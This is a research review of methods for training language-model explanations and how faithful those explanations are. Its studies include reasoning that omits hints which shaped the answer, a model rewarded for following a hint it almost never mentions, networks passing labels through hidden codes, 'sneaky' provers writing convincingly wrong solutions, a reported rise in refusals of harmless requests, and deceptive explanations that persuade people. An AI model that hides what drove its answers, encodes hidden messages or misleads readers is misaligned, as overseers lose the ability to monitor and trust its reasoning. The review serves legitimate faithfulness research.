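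The study is strong evidence that a model can benefit from text without using its apparent meaning, but weaker evidence that language models usually do so. The researchers trained some models on irrelevant records from the start, so those models had no chance to learn to use relevant ones. A model trained on correct records may still use them. When the researchers replaced only some of the correct records, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of irrelevant records grew. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness, but we would also expect the initial fall if the models had been using the content of the correct records.

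The standard for a valid record was also strict, since one wrong step among hundreds made the whole record invalid. The share of valid records could therefore fall because of small errors in searches that were still mostly useful. But Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model. They hold that explanations can have a readable meaning but don't need one to improve accuracy.

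They also warn against treating a long explanation as a sign of careful work. The length of the models' records had almost no linear relationship to the number of steps A\* needed. Given 100 trivial problems with no walls between the start and the goal, a model trained on mazes found a correct path in only five, and often wrote until it ran out of space.

Researchers can detect this failure by replacing an explanation with dots or with text from another problem. If accuracy falls when they delete the explanation but not when they replace it, the model probably doesn't need the explanation's meaning. Lanham and colleagues' model gained nothing from dots, but that result is less conclusive, because a model may be unable to use unfamiliar text that it could learn to use.

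### Losing readability

An outcome reward also does nothing to keep explanations readable. A sentence that switches languages halfway through gets the same reward as a clear one if both lead to the same answer. Pretraining gives the model a strong tendency to write ordinary sentences, but each update can change that tendency, and the reward doesn't correct the change.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek trained it from a pretrained model with GRPO. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its explanations were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

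For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of examples with a more conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the target language is English, an explanation with 90 English words out of 100 scores 0.9. Training adds this score to the reward for the answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues report that adding it slightly reduced performance but made the explanations more readable.

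DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the test behind this statement. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, the model performed about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. The loss seems minor, although the test used one fairly small model that had already learned to reason from worked examples.

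The measure counts words in the right language regardless of whether they make sense, so fluent nonsense in English would get a full score. Before a later round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek also removed explanations with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the model's output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read".

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied why this happens. They prove that training with an outcome reward doesn't limit how far a model's language can drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In their experiments, drift arose specifically on novel reasoning tasks, where training couldn't simply draw the required behaviour out of the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues' model wrote gibberish for a different reason. It was trained on random percentages, so there was nothing to learn.

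Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can expect, which suggests that developers can't make explanations easier to monitor without losing some performance on the hardest new tasks. The loss was small in DeepSeek's test, but DeepSeek's model had already learned similar reasoning from examples. If Sullivan and Koller are right about novel tasks, that test may understate the loss when a model has to learn something new.

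Researchers disagree about how common illegible explanations are. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tested 14 models and found that the open models DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave their final answers in clear language. Claude models' reasoning was more legible.

But some of the illegibility may come from how a hosting company runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test of DeepSeek-R1 on graduate-level science questions, using a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no explanation scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Both companies apparently used the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. The result doesn't rule out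 drift during training, but it makes the original figures for DeepSeek-R1 hard to rely on.

Garbled text might also be useful to the model as shorthand. A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts this for OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Repeating a word is hardly efficient, and the commenter thinks o3's language drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. Text like this could still help by giving the model room to compute, so text can become unreadable and lose its meaning at the same time.

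An explanation can also be grammatical but hard to follow because it skips steps. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by checking whether a weaker model could continue the reasoning. They collected 84,396 explanations of mathematics, science and logic problems, cut each one off at many points, and gave the beginnings to two small models. An explanation scored well if it helped the small models reach the correct answer throughout, not only at the end.

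Among the 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to give slightly less helpful explanations (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came 11th for helpfulness. Large exceptions included Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1, which came third for helpfulness. The models differ in size, design and training data, so we can't conclude from the correlation that rewarding correct answers made explanations less helpful. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after training to measure that effect.

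### Leaving out what influenced the answer

A clear and relevant explanation can still omit what actually influenced the answer. Suppose a file attached to a multiple-choice question accidentally reveals which option is correct. The model can use the file to choose that option, then write a plausible scientific argument for it. An outcome reward is the same whether or not the explanation mentions the file.

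Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models the same question with and without a hint. Some hints were a user's suggestion or a visual pattern in earlier examples, while others were more suspicious, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its explanation mentioned using the hint.

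For example, suppose a hint makes a model change its answers to 200 questions, and the explanation acknowledges the hint in 50 of them, for a disclosure rate of 25%. Some answers would have changed by chance, so the researchers corrected for how often answers changed to options the hint didn't suggest.

When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The explanations that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity wasn't the cause.

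They also trained a model with an outcome reward on mathematics and programming. Disclosure rose substantially at first, then levelled off at about 28% on one set of general-knowledge questions and 20% on a harder set of science questions. The early rise makes sense if training taught the model to do more of its reasoning in the explanation, since influences that pass through the text are more likely to appear in it. But the model could still use a hint without mentioning it, and the reward did nothing to discourage this.

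In another experiment, the researchers built six training environments in which a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the reward favoured that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The setup was artificial, but a flaw in a real scoring rule could also teach a model to rely on something it doesn't disclose.

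Some newer measurements are higher. In Jia, Benton and Easley's 2026 experiments, both models acknowledged the hints in more than half of the cases where the hints had changed their answers. This doesn't show that disclosure has improved in general, because the two studies used different models, hints and judges. A model's disclosure rate applies only to the influence tested. Researchers can test only the influences that somebody has thought of, and an explanation that discloses an obvious hint may still omit a bias towards the second option.

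*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) compared training on correct labels with training directly on explanations. Both used supervised fine-tuning, and the models explained their answers after giving them, so the study didn't test an outcome reward or explain-then-predict. It still shows whether explanations become more faithful as predictions improve.

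The researchers used two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and three tasks: judging the sentiment of a short message, deciding how two sentences are related, and classifying news by topic. They asked the models to explain their answers by naming the most important word, blanking it out, or changing one word so that the answer would change. For "I hate waking up early", a model might name "hate" as the reason for answering "negative". The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if removing or changing the word altered the model's answer.

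Doi and colleagues constructed better explanations from the models' own behaviour. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell:

influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the word)

If the probability of "negative" falls from 90% to 40% without "hate" and to 88% without "early", the words' influences are 50 and 2 percentage points. The constructed explanation then uses "hate", without anyone having to decide which word should matter.

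The table averages the results over both models and all three forms of explanation:

| Task | Faithful before training | After training on correct labels | After training on constructed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 16% | 14% | 31% |
| Sentence pairs | 21% | 21% | 30% |
| News topics | 16% | 8% | 29% |

Training on labels raised average accuracy from 72% to 90% on sentiment, from 79% to 91% on sentence pairs and from 78% to 90% on news. The explanations became no more faithful on sentiment or sentence pairs, and the share of faithful explanations fell by about half on news. Training on constructed explanations improved faithfulness in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and form.

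The pass rate on news may have fallen even if the models chose words just as well, because a more accurate model may rely on several clues, so removing any one of them is less likely to change its answer. The pass rate also can't approach 100% when no single word is decisive. On sentiment, even the constructed explanations that named a word passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. After training on them, the models produced explanations that passed almost as often, at 30% and 26%.

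Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. After the larger model learned to name important words in sentiment messages, the share of faithful explanations rose by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news. The other two forms of explanation transferred poorly to new tasks.

The constructed explanations gave the models information that correct labels don't contain, namely which words had affected their own answers. Such examples would be harder to construct for explanations that come before the answer. As Doi and colleagues point out, each step of such an explanation has to influence the later steps as well as the final prediction, so blanking out one word at a time would not be enough.

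## What changes when a second model must predict from the explanation?

A model trained with an outcome reward can predict without relying on its explanation, because the same network receives the question and makes the prediction. Alternatively, one model, the writer, can produce an explanation, and a second model, the reader, can predict from it. The writer's reward depends on how well the reader predicts.

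Let V(z) be the average reward of the reader's predictions after explanation z. The writer's gradient is then

E[V(z) · ∇log p(z | x)]

This is the first term in the ordinary gradient. The second term, which trains the step from explanation to prediction, now updates the reader's parameters, or disappears if they are fixed. The writer gets no reward for an answer that the reader can't recover, so training favours explanations that contain enough for that reader to predict the answer.

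Having a second model predict from the explanations doesn't ensure that they are sound. The false rule that people always choose the largest prize would still earn almost the full reward whenever it led the second model to a number close to the true one. The model that writes the explanation also doesn't have to use it, and may have settled on an answer before writing it.

### Selecting words from a review

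Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early version in which the explanation is a selection of words from the input. Their data were beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. A network called the generator selects some of the words in a review, and a second network, the encoder, predicts the rating from those words alone. Both networks train together to minimize

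cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches)

A switch is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The first penalty keeps the selection short, and the second favours phrases over scattered words. Three consecutive words in the middle of a review have two switches, while three separate words have six. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ at 0.0003, one of their settings, the total penalty is 0.0021 for the phrase and 0.0045 for the scattered words. Selecting the scattered words instead of the phrase is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.0024. That is a large reduction, since a network that reads the whole review has an average squared error of 0.0087.

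The generator's choices are all-or-nothing, so Lei and colleagues trained it by sampling selections and weighting each by its cost, as in the gradient above. Nobody showed it which words to select. To test it, they used nearly 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the aspect that each sentence described:

| Aspect | Selected words from the right sentences | Same measure for an attention-based network |
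|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Smell | 95.1% | 88.4% |
| Palate | 80.2% | 65.3% |

Lei and colleagues got this result partly by preparing the data carefully. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its appearance too, so praise for the taste would often have predicted the appearance rating. They therefore trained on reviews whose ratings differed more between aspects. The test was also lenient, because any word from the right sentence counted as correct, however little it explained.

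*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes the main attraction of this design as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The encoder never receives those words, so they can't affect its prediction directly. But the generator reads the whole review, so an unselected word can still influence which words it selects.

### Private codes

This gap allows the two networks to communicate the rating through a code. Suppose the generator works out the rating itself, then selects a single full stop if the review is positive and a single comma if it is negative. The encoder learns that a full stop means a high rating, and its predictions are accurate. Selecting one word, with two switches, incurs a penalty of 0.0015, which is less than the penalty for a phrase. The penalties meant to keep explanations readable therefore encourage the code.

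*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this degeneration and gives another example, in which the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. Each selection is short and lets the encoder predict the label, but doesn't explain it. The problem gets worse if the generator receives a predicted label before it selects, because it then only has to encode that label.

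In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case in images of handwritten digits. One network selected a single pixel from each image, and another identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well, but its position can if the first network has recognized the digit. They also proved that if the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are possible answers, the best solution to this kind of joint training selects at most one feature.

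A less obvious code can hide an important feature. In one of Jethani and colleagues' examples, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's death. The selector can use the blood test to choose between the two and select only that one. The predictor infers the blood result from which one it receives, so the explanation leaves out a test that affected every prediction.

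Researchers have tried several fixes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that predicts the label from the words the generator leaves out, and penalizes the generator unless those predictions are worse than predictions from the selected words by a set margin. If the generator selects only a comma, the remaining words still include "looks pretty gross", so the third network predicts well and the generator is penalized. On one negative review, this version selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Another version, which had no third network and gave the generator the predicted label, selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

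*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) adds a rival generator trained to make texts of one class look like texts of the other. The rival can easily select a comma too, so punctuation stops being a useful signal. *FR* (2022) makes the generator and the encoder share the part of the network that represents words. According to the paper's analysis, this prevents the encoder from reliably decoding uninformative selections.

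Jethani and colleagues instead stop the predictor from adapting to the selector. They train it on random selections of features, so it learns what those features normally indicate. A comma chosen at random is about as likely to come from a positive review as from a negative one, so the selector can no longer use a comma to signal the label.

Written explanations leave far more room for codes than selected words do, because a writer could encode a label in its opening word or choice of synonyms. They also leave no unselected words for a third network to read. Jethani and colleagues' approach carries over more easily, because a developer can keep the reader fixed or use one that never trained with the writer. But *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) points out that a generator can also exploit biases the predictor already has, including some from pretraining,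 in ways that people can't see.

### Provers and verifiers

A reader can also learn to resist misleading explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, several generations behind current ones. They first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

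Kirchner and colleagues then added a verifier, a smaller model that reads a complete solution and estimates whether its answer is correct, whereas Lei and colleagues' encoder had to produce the answer itself. A prompt assigns the prover, the model that writes the solutions, a helpful or sneaky role. In both roles the prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

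Let s be the verifier's score for a solution, minus its average score for the prover's other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The helpful prover's reward is

- s, if s is positive and the answer is correct
- −s, if s is positive and the answer is wrong
- −1, if s is zero or negative.

The first two cases are reversed for the sneaky prover. A correct solution that the verifier scores below average for convincingness therefore gets −1, while a wrong one that scores 0.8 above average gets −0.8. Kirchner and colleagues prioritized convincingness over correctness because the opposite priority made progress less stable.

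Each round begins by training a new verifier on solutions from the original model and all the previous provers, so solutions that fooled one verifier become training examples for the next. This gives some protection against unsound reasoning, which rewarding only the reader's success doesn't provide. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors, and its errors became more subtle.

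By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and the solutions were correct more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The verifier's size mattered. The method behaved similarly when the verifier had between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only one ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were also hard to follow. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have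 fixed both cases.

The researchers tested only one fairly easy set of problems, all with known correct answers. The loss of accuracy may also be larger than necessary, because they required the prover's own working to be readable. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn its working into a clear proof. That might reduce accuracy less, but the proof would then be a post hoc explanation of the answer.

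### Several listeners

Another way to use readers is to have them finish the reasoning. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's explanation after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three other models, called listeners, each continue from all three points and give their own answers. The original model, the speaker, earns one point for each of the nine continuations that reaches its answer, even if that answer is wrong.

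Training on agreement alone made the speaker less accurate. Adding a reward for correct answers didn't work well either, because the accuracy part of the reward stopped improving. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore separated the two goals. They trained the speaker on agreement with GRPO, then used supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, with the explanation's tokens excluded from the training target. They call the full method REMUL. The table averages their results for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems:

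| Training | Accuracy | Disclosed a hint | Truncation score | Inserted-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Agreement and correctness in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |

The last two columns are higher when the model needs more of its explanation to answer correctly, and when mistakes inserted into the explanation do more damage. REMUL improved slightly on the untrained model in all four columns. One of the four problem sets has only 120 questions, so a two-point difference there is two or three answers. The best evidence comes from a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 35.7% and disclosure from 67.3% to 70.1%.

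The truncation score depends on how often the model is right when it has only part of its explanation, so a model that is wrong more often could score higher for that reason alone. This may account for some of the gain from training on agreement. It can't account for REMUL's gain, because REMUL was also more accurate than the untrained model.

The separate fine-tuning on answers recovered about five points of accuracy, but all three measures of faithfulness fell slightly from their levels after training on agreement. We would expect this from training a model towards the correct answer regardless of its explanation, a practice that Zhou and colleagues suspected of encouraging poor reasoning.

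Using different listeners also helped. When Sivakumaran and colleagues used three copies of the speaker instead, accuracy hardly changed but most of the gain in disclosure disappeared. This fits the worry about private codes, since copies of the speaker share its habits and may follow hints that other models would miss. With one randomly chosen listener at a time, accuracy fell slightly below the untrained model's.

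The listeners also see the question, so on an easy problem they can reach the speaker's answer without the explanation. The reward is then a weak measure of the explanation's quality. A speaker could also get the full reward by stating its answer in the first quarter of the explanation. The higher truncation scores suggest that this wasn't the main effect, because an early answer would have made the rest of the explanation less necessary.

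Both of these projects found some tension between readable explanations and accurate answers. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that the tension arises from treating the two as separate goals. Li's system uses one language model to describe patterns in data, a second to predict from the descriptions, and a third to revise the prompts until explanations and predictions align. It outperformed specialized methods at predicting which customers would leave, how long patients would survive, and what viewers would click on. On such tasks, a description of a pattern can give the predictor information it lacks. The result may not carry over to a puzzle-solving model that has to make its own reasoning readable.

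### Predicting the model's own behaviour

In all the designs so far except the agreement reward, success means matching a fact about the world, such as a rating or the answer to a sum. A reader can instead try to predict what the model will do on other inputs. This makes simulatability a training reward, and it can reward explanations that state the model's biases. If a model tends to favour whichever option comes second, a reader can predict its choices better from an explanation that states this than from a plausible argument about average payoffs.

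*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) divides simulatability into two parts. Generality is how far an explanation lets a reader infer the model's answers to new questions, and precision is how often those inferences are correct. The explanation "I consider everything relevant" doesn't help a reader infer any new answers, whereas "I predict that most people will take a gamble if its usual loss is under $5" covers many gambles, and a reader can check it against the model's predictions.

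Hase and colleagues had already used simulatability as a training target in 2020. They trained a model to write explanations that helped the simulator predict the model's answers, and penalized explanations that gave the answer away. They did not train the model's answers to agree with the simulator, so the model couldn't improve its score by becoming easier to predict.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, allow training in both directions. In one prompt, the model describes how it handles a certain kind of request. In a separate prompt, it responds to a request of that kind. It sees neither text while writing the other, so this isn't explain-then-predict, and the description can't influence the particular response. The reward φ measures how well the two match, and its gradient again has two terms:

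E[φ · ∇log p(behaviour)] + E[φ · ∇log p(explanation)]

Using only the second term trains the description to fit the behaviour. Using only the first trains the behaviour to fit the description.

Pres and colleagues first tested 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. The model first learned to produce realistic flips for all 100 coins, and to state the probability of heads for only 50. For 40 others, they then rewarded it for stating a probability under which its own flips were likely. Suppose it produces seven heads in ten flips. The logarithm of the probability of that sequence is −6.1 if the stated chance of heads is 70%, −6.9 if it is 50% and −7.6 if it is 90%, so stating 70% earns the highest reward of the three.

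This training excluded the last ten coins. For these, the R² between the model's stated probabilities and its own flips rose from 0.24 before the training to 0.64 after it. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than stating the average every time. A model that had been told the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins reached about the same R², 0.62. Ten coins is a small test, but the result suggests that the model had learned to report something about its own behaviour, beyond memorizing the right number for each coin.

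The second test concerned when Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request. The model wrote a short rule for each category, such as requests that elicit hate speech, and a jury of language-model judges with different ethical outlooks scored whether its responses followed the rule. Pres and colleagues then gave the rules to another model, Gemini, which predicted whether Llama would refuse 400 new requests near the boundary. They measured

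gain = (accuracy with rule − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If Gemini is right 60% of the time without the rule and 90% with it, the gain is 0.75, or three quarters of the possible improvement. In another test, Gemini used each rule to write a new request that the model ought to refuse:

| What training changed | Gain from the rule | Refused when the rule implied it would |
|---|---|---|
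| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |

Before training, the rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. After training on explanations, they were very informative.

In early attempts, the model often ended up saying only that its principle was to "be safe", which fits almost any response and so doesn't help predict one. Pres and colleagues had to prescribe a structure for the rules and add rewards that discourage blanket refusal. The training requests also have to include some that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with almost everything, so a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one.

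### Explaining a different model

When a separate model writes the explanations, the behaviour being explained can stay fixed. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model, OPeX, to describe how another model makes its decisions. It uses GRPO, rewarding each explanation for how well the other model's predictions can be reproduced from it, both on examples OPeX has seen (recoverability) and on new inputs (simulatability).

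OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, ahead of GPT-4o, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and explanations written by people. The gap between its two scores shows why the test needs new inputs, since an explanation can fit nearly every example it was based on and still mislead a reader about some new ones.

A stricter test changes the feature that an explanation names and checks whether the behaviour changes too. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the older kind of reward model, which only gives scores. Its explainer receives a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response to the same prompt, and names specific behaviours that might account for the difference. Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation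 passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

For example, the explainer might propose that a reward model gives higher scores to padded responses. The editor could rewrite "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to say the same thing twice. The proposal passes if this edit raises the score and cutting padding from the other response lowers it.

He and colleagues paired proposals that passed with proposals that failed, and trained the explainer to prefer the former using Direct Preference Optimization, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX:

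| Explainer | Passed both edits | Predicted the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating GPT-4o | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on test results | 48.4% | 91.6% |

A small model thus outperformed the much larger one it had first learned from. But more than half of its proposals still failed at least one of the edits, even though they usually pointed to the right response. An explanation can be good enough to predict a choice and still name the wrong cause. Some failures may also come from the editing, since it is hard to remove one quality from a text without changing others.

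He and colleagues also used the explanations to identify six habits that raised scores without improving responses, including padding and overconfident wording. They added these habits to worse responses and trained three reward models to keep preferring the better ones. On a benchmark that tests resistance to such tricks, one of the three, FsfairX, improved from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The advantage over ordinary data was 2.5 points for the second model and 0.4 for the third.

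### When behaviour changes to fit the explanation

If a reward depends on agreement between a model and its reader, the model can increase its reward by explaining itself better or by changing its behavior to be easier to explain. Whether the second is a problem depends on what the explanation is for.

Changing a prediction to match what a reader would infer from the explanation is a fault when the model is supposed to predict something about the world. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 71% of people will take a gamble, for reasons that are hard to put into words. A reader given the simpler rule that people prefer the higher average payoff predicts 90%. The model could reach full agreement by changing its own prediction to 90%, but 71% of people would still take the gamble, so its outcome reward would fall from 1 to 0.81. Sivakumaran and colleagues' speaker may have done something similar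 when it was trained on agreement alone, since it lost about three points of accuracy.

Training that changes a model's behaviour is also a problem when an auditor wants to know how the existing model behaves. Pres and colleagues penalize changes in behaviour while they train the explanations. Malladi and Srivastava avoid the problem by training a separate explainer, as do He and colleagues.

When the explanation states a rule that the model ought to follow, however, the developer would normally want to keep the rule and change any behaviour that breaks it. For example, a model might say that it refuses to help with harassment and then help. When Pres and colleagues trained behaviour to match the stated rules, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful responses fell from 15% to 0.5%. Training the explanations and behaviour together lowered it to 3.5%.

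Those figures don't show that consistency itself made the model safer, because the judges who scored the responses brought their own views of what was harmful. A comparison model, trained on the judges' opinions without any stated rule, slightly outperformed the behaviour-trained model on newly written requests. Refusals of ordinary, harmless requests also rose from 1% to 10%, which users would notice. Because the rules stayed vague, they became even less helpful to Gemini, although the jury rated the responses as more consistent with them.

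Training a model's behaviour to fit a rule also doesn't make the rule a good one. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The rule is easy to simulate, and knowing it would help an auditor, but a model that followed it would turn away historians and help anyone who used a different word. They also warn that this kind of training may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to describe. General knowledge scores stayed within about two points of the original model's, but a multiple-choice test is unlikely to detect the loss of such strategies.

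## Do explanations trained for accuracy help people decide?

An explanation that lets another language model predict an answer may still be of little use to a person. Studies of human readers measure three different outcomes: whether people like an explanation, find it understandable, and make better decisions with it. For example, volunteers preferred Zhu and colleagues' trained explanations of risky choices, which is evidence only that people liked the explanations.

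Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who already had the model's input and prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it would contain no new information. Explanations can help real people only because people don't make full use of the information they have. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

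### Explanations that people can follow

The explanations that are best for training a model may not be the ones people find easiest to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati fine-tuned four language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about which events in a passage overlapped in time. Before each answer, the training examples contained one of four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning, a summary of it, a separate explanation based on it, or correct steps generated by a program. A hundred people each rated five examples of one kind, on a scale from 1 to 5:

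| Text before the answer | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Separate explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps from a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people found that reasoning the hardest to follow. The program's steps were the easiest to follow and among the least useful for training. Length may explain part of this, because a model can learn more from long reasoning, but people have to read more. The summaries had to be under 100 words. Bhambri and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so they didn't test how an outcome reward changes readability. In Sivakumaran and colleagues' experiments with listeners, training on correct answers alone lowered readability by 2.1 points, but a language model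 gave those ratings.

People's sense that they understand an explanation is also a poor guide to how well they decide. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer:

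| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

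People were most likely to find the one-sided arguments helpful, although a different model had written them afterwards. Those arguments also led people to accept the most wrong answers. People rated the raw reasoning least helpful, but their judgments when using it tied for the best.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, raw reasoning raised people's acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. With 25 people in each group, each acceptance rate was based on only about 100 judgments, so most of these differences could be chance.

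### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Larger experiments also suggest that explanations make people rely more on AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but their decisions were no more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones.

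In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether true answers are easier to argue for than false ones. They had GPT-4.5 discuss questions about physics, probability and logic with people and argue for an assigned answer, true or false. In the final conversation of one experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and true answers 76% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

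Across experiments by Jones and colleagues, people made better decisions about when to follow an assistant if they found out the truth afterwards. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-correct assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-correct assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. These conversations were more persuasive than simply stating an answer, so a single written explanation may have a weaker effect.

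Other studies found that written explanations can mislead people too:

- *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people without AI experience often abandoned a correct first choice when the AI suggested a wrong one. With a text explanation, they did so 73.3% of the time.
- In an experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that deceptive explanations of trivia and news headlines were more persuasive than honest ones.
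- Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, found that arguments written by language models changed people's judgments even on common-sense questions.

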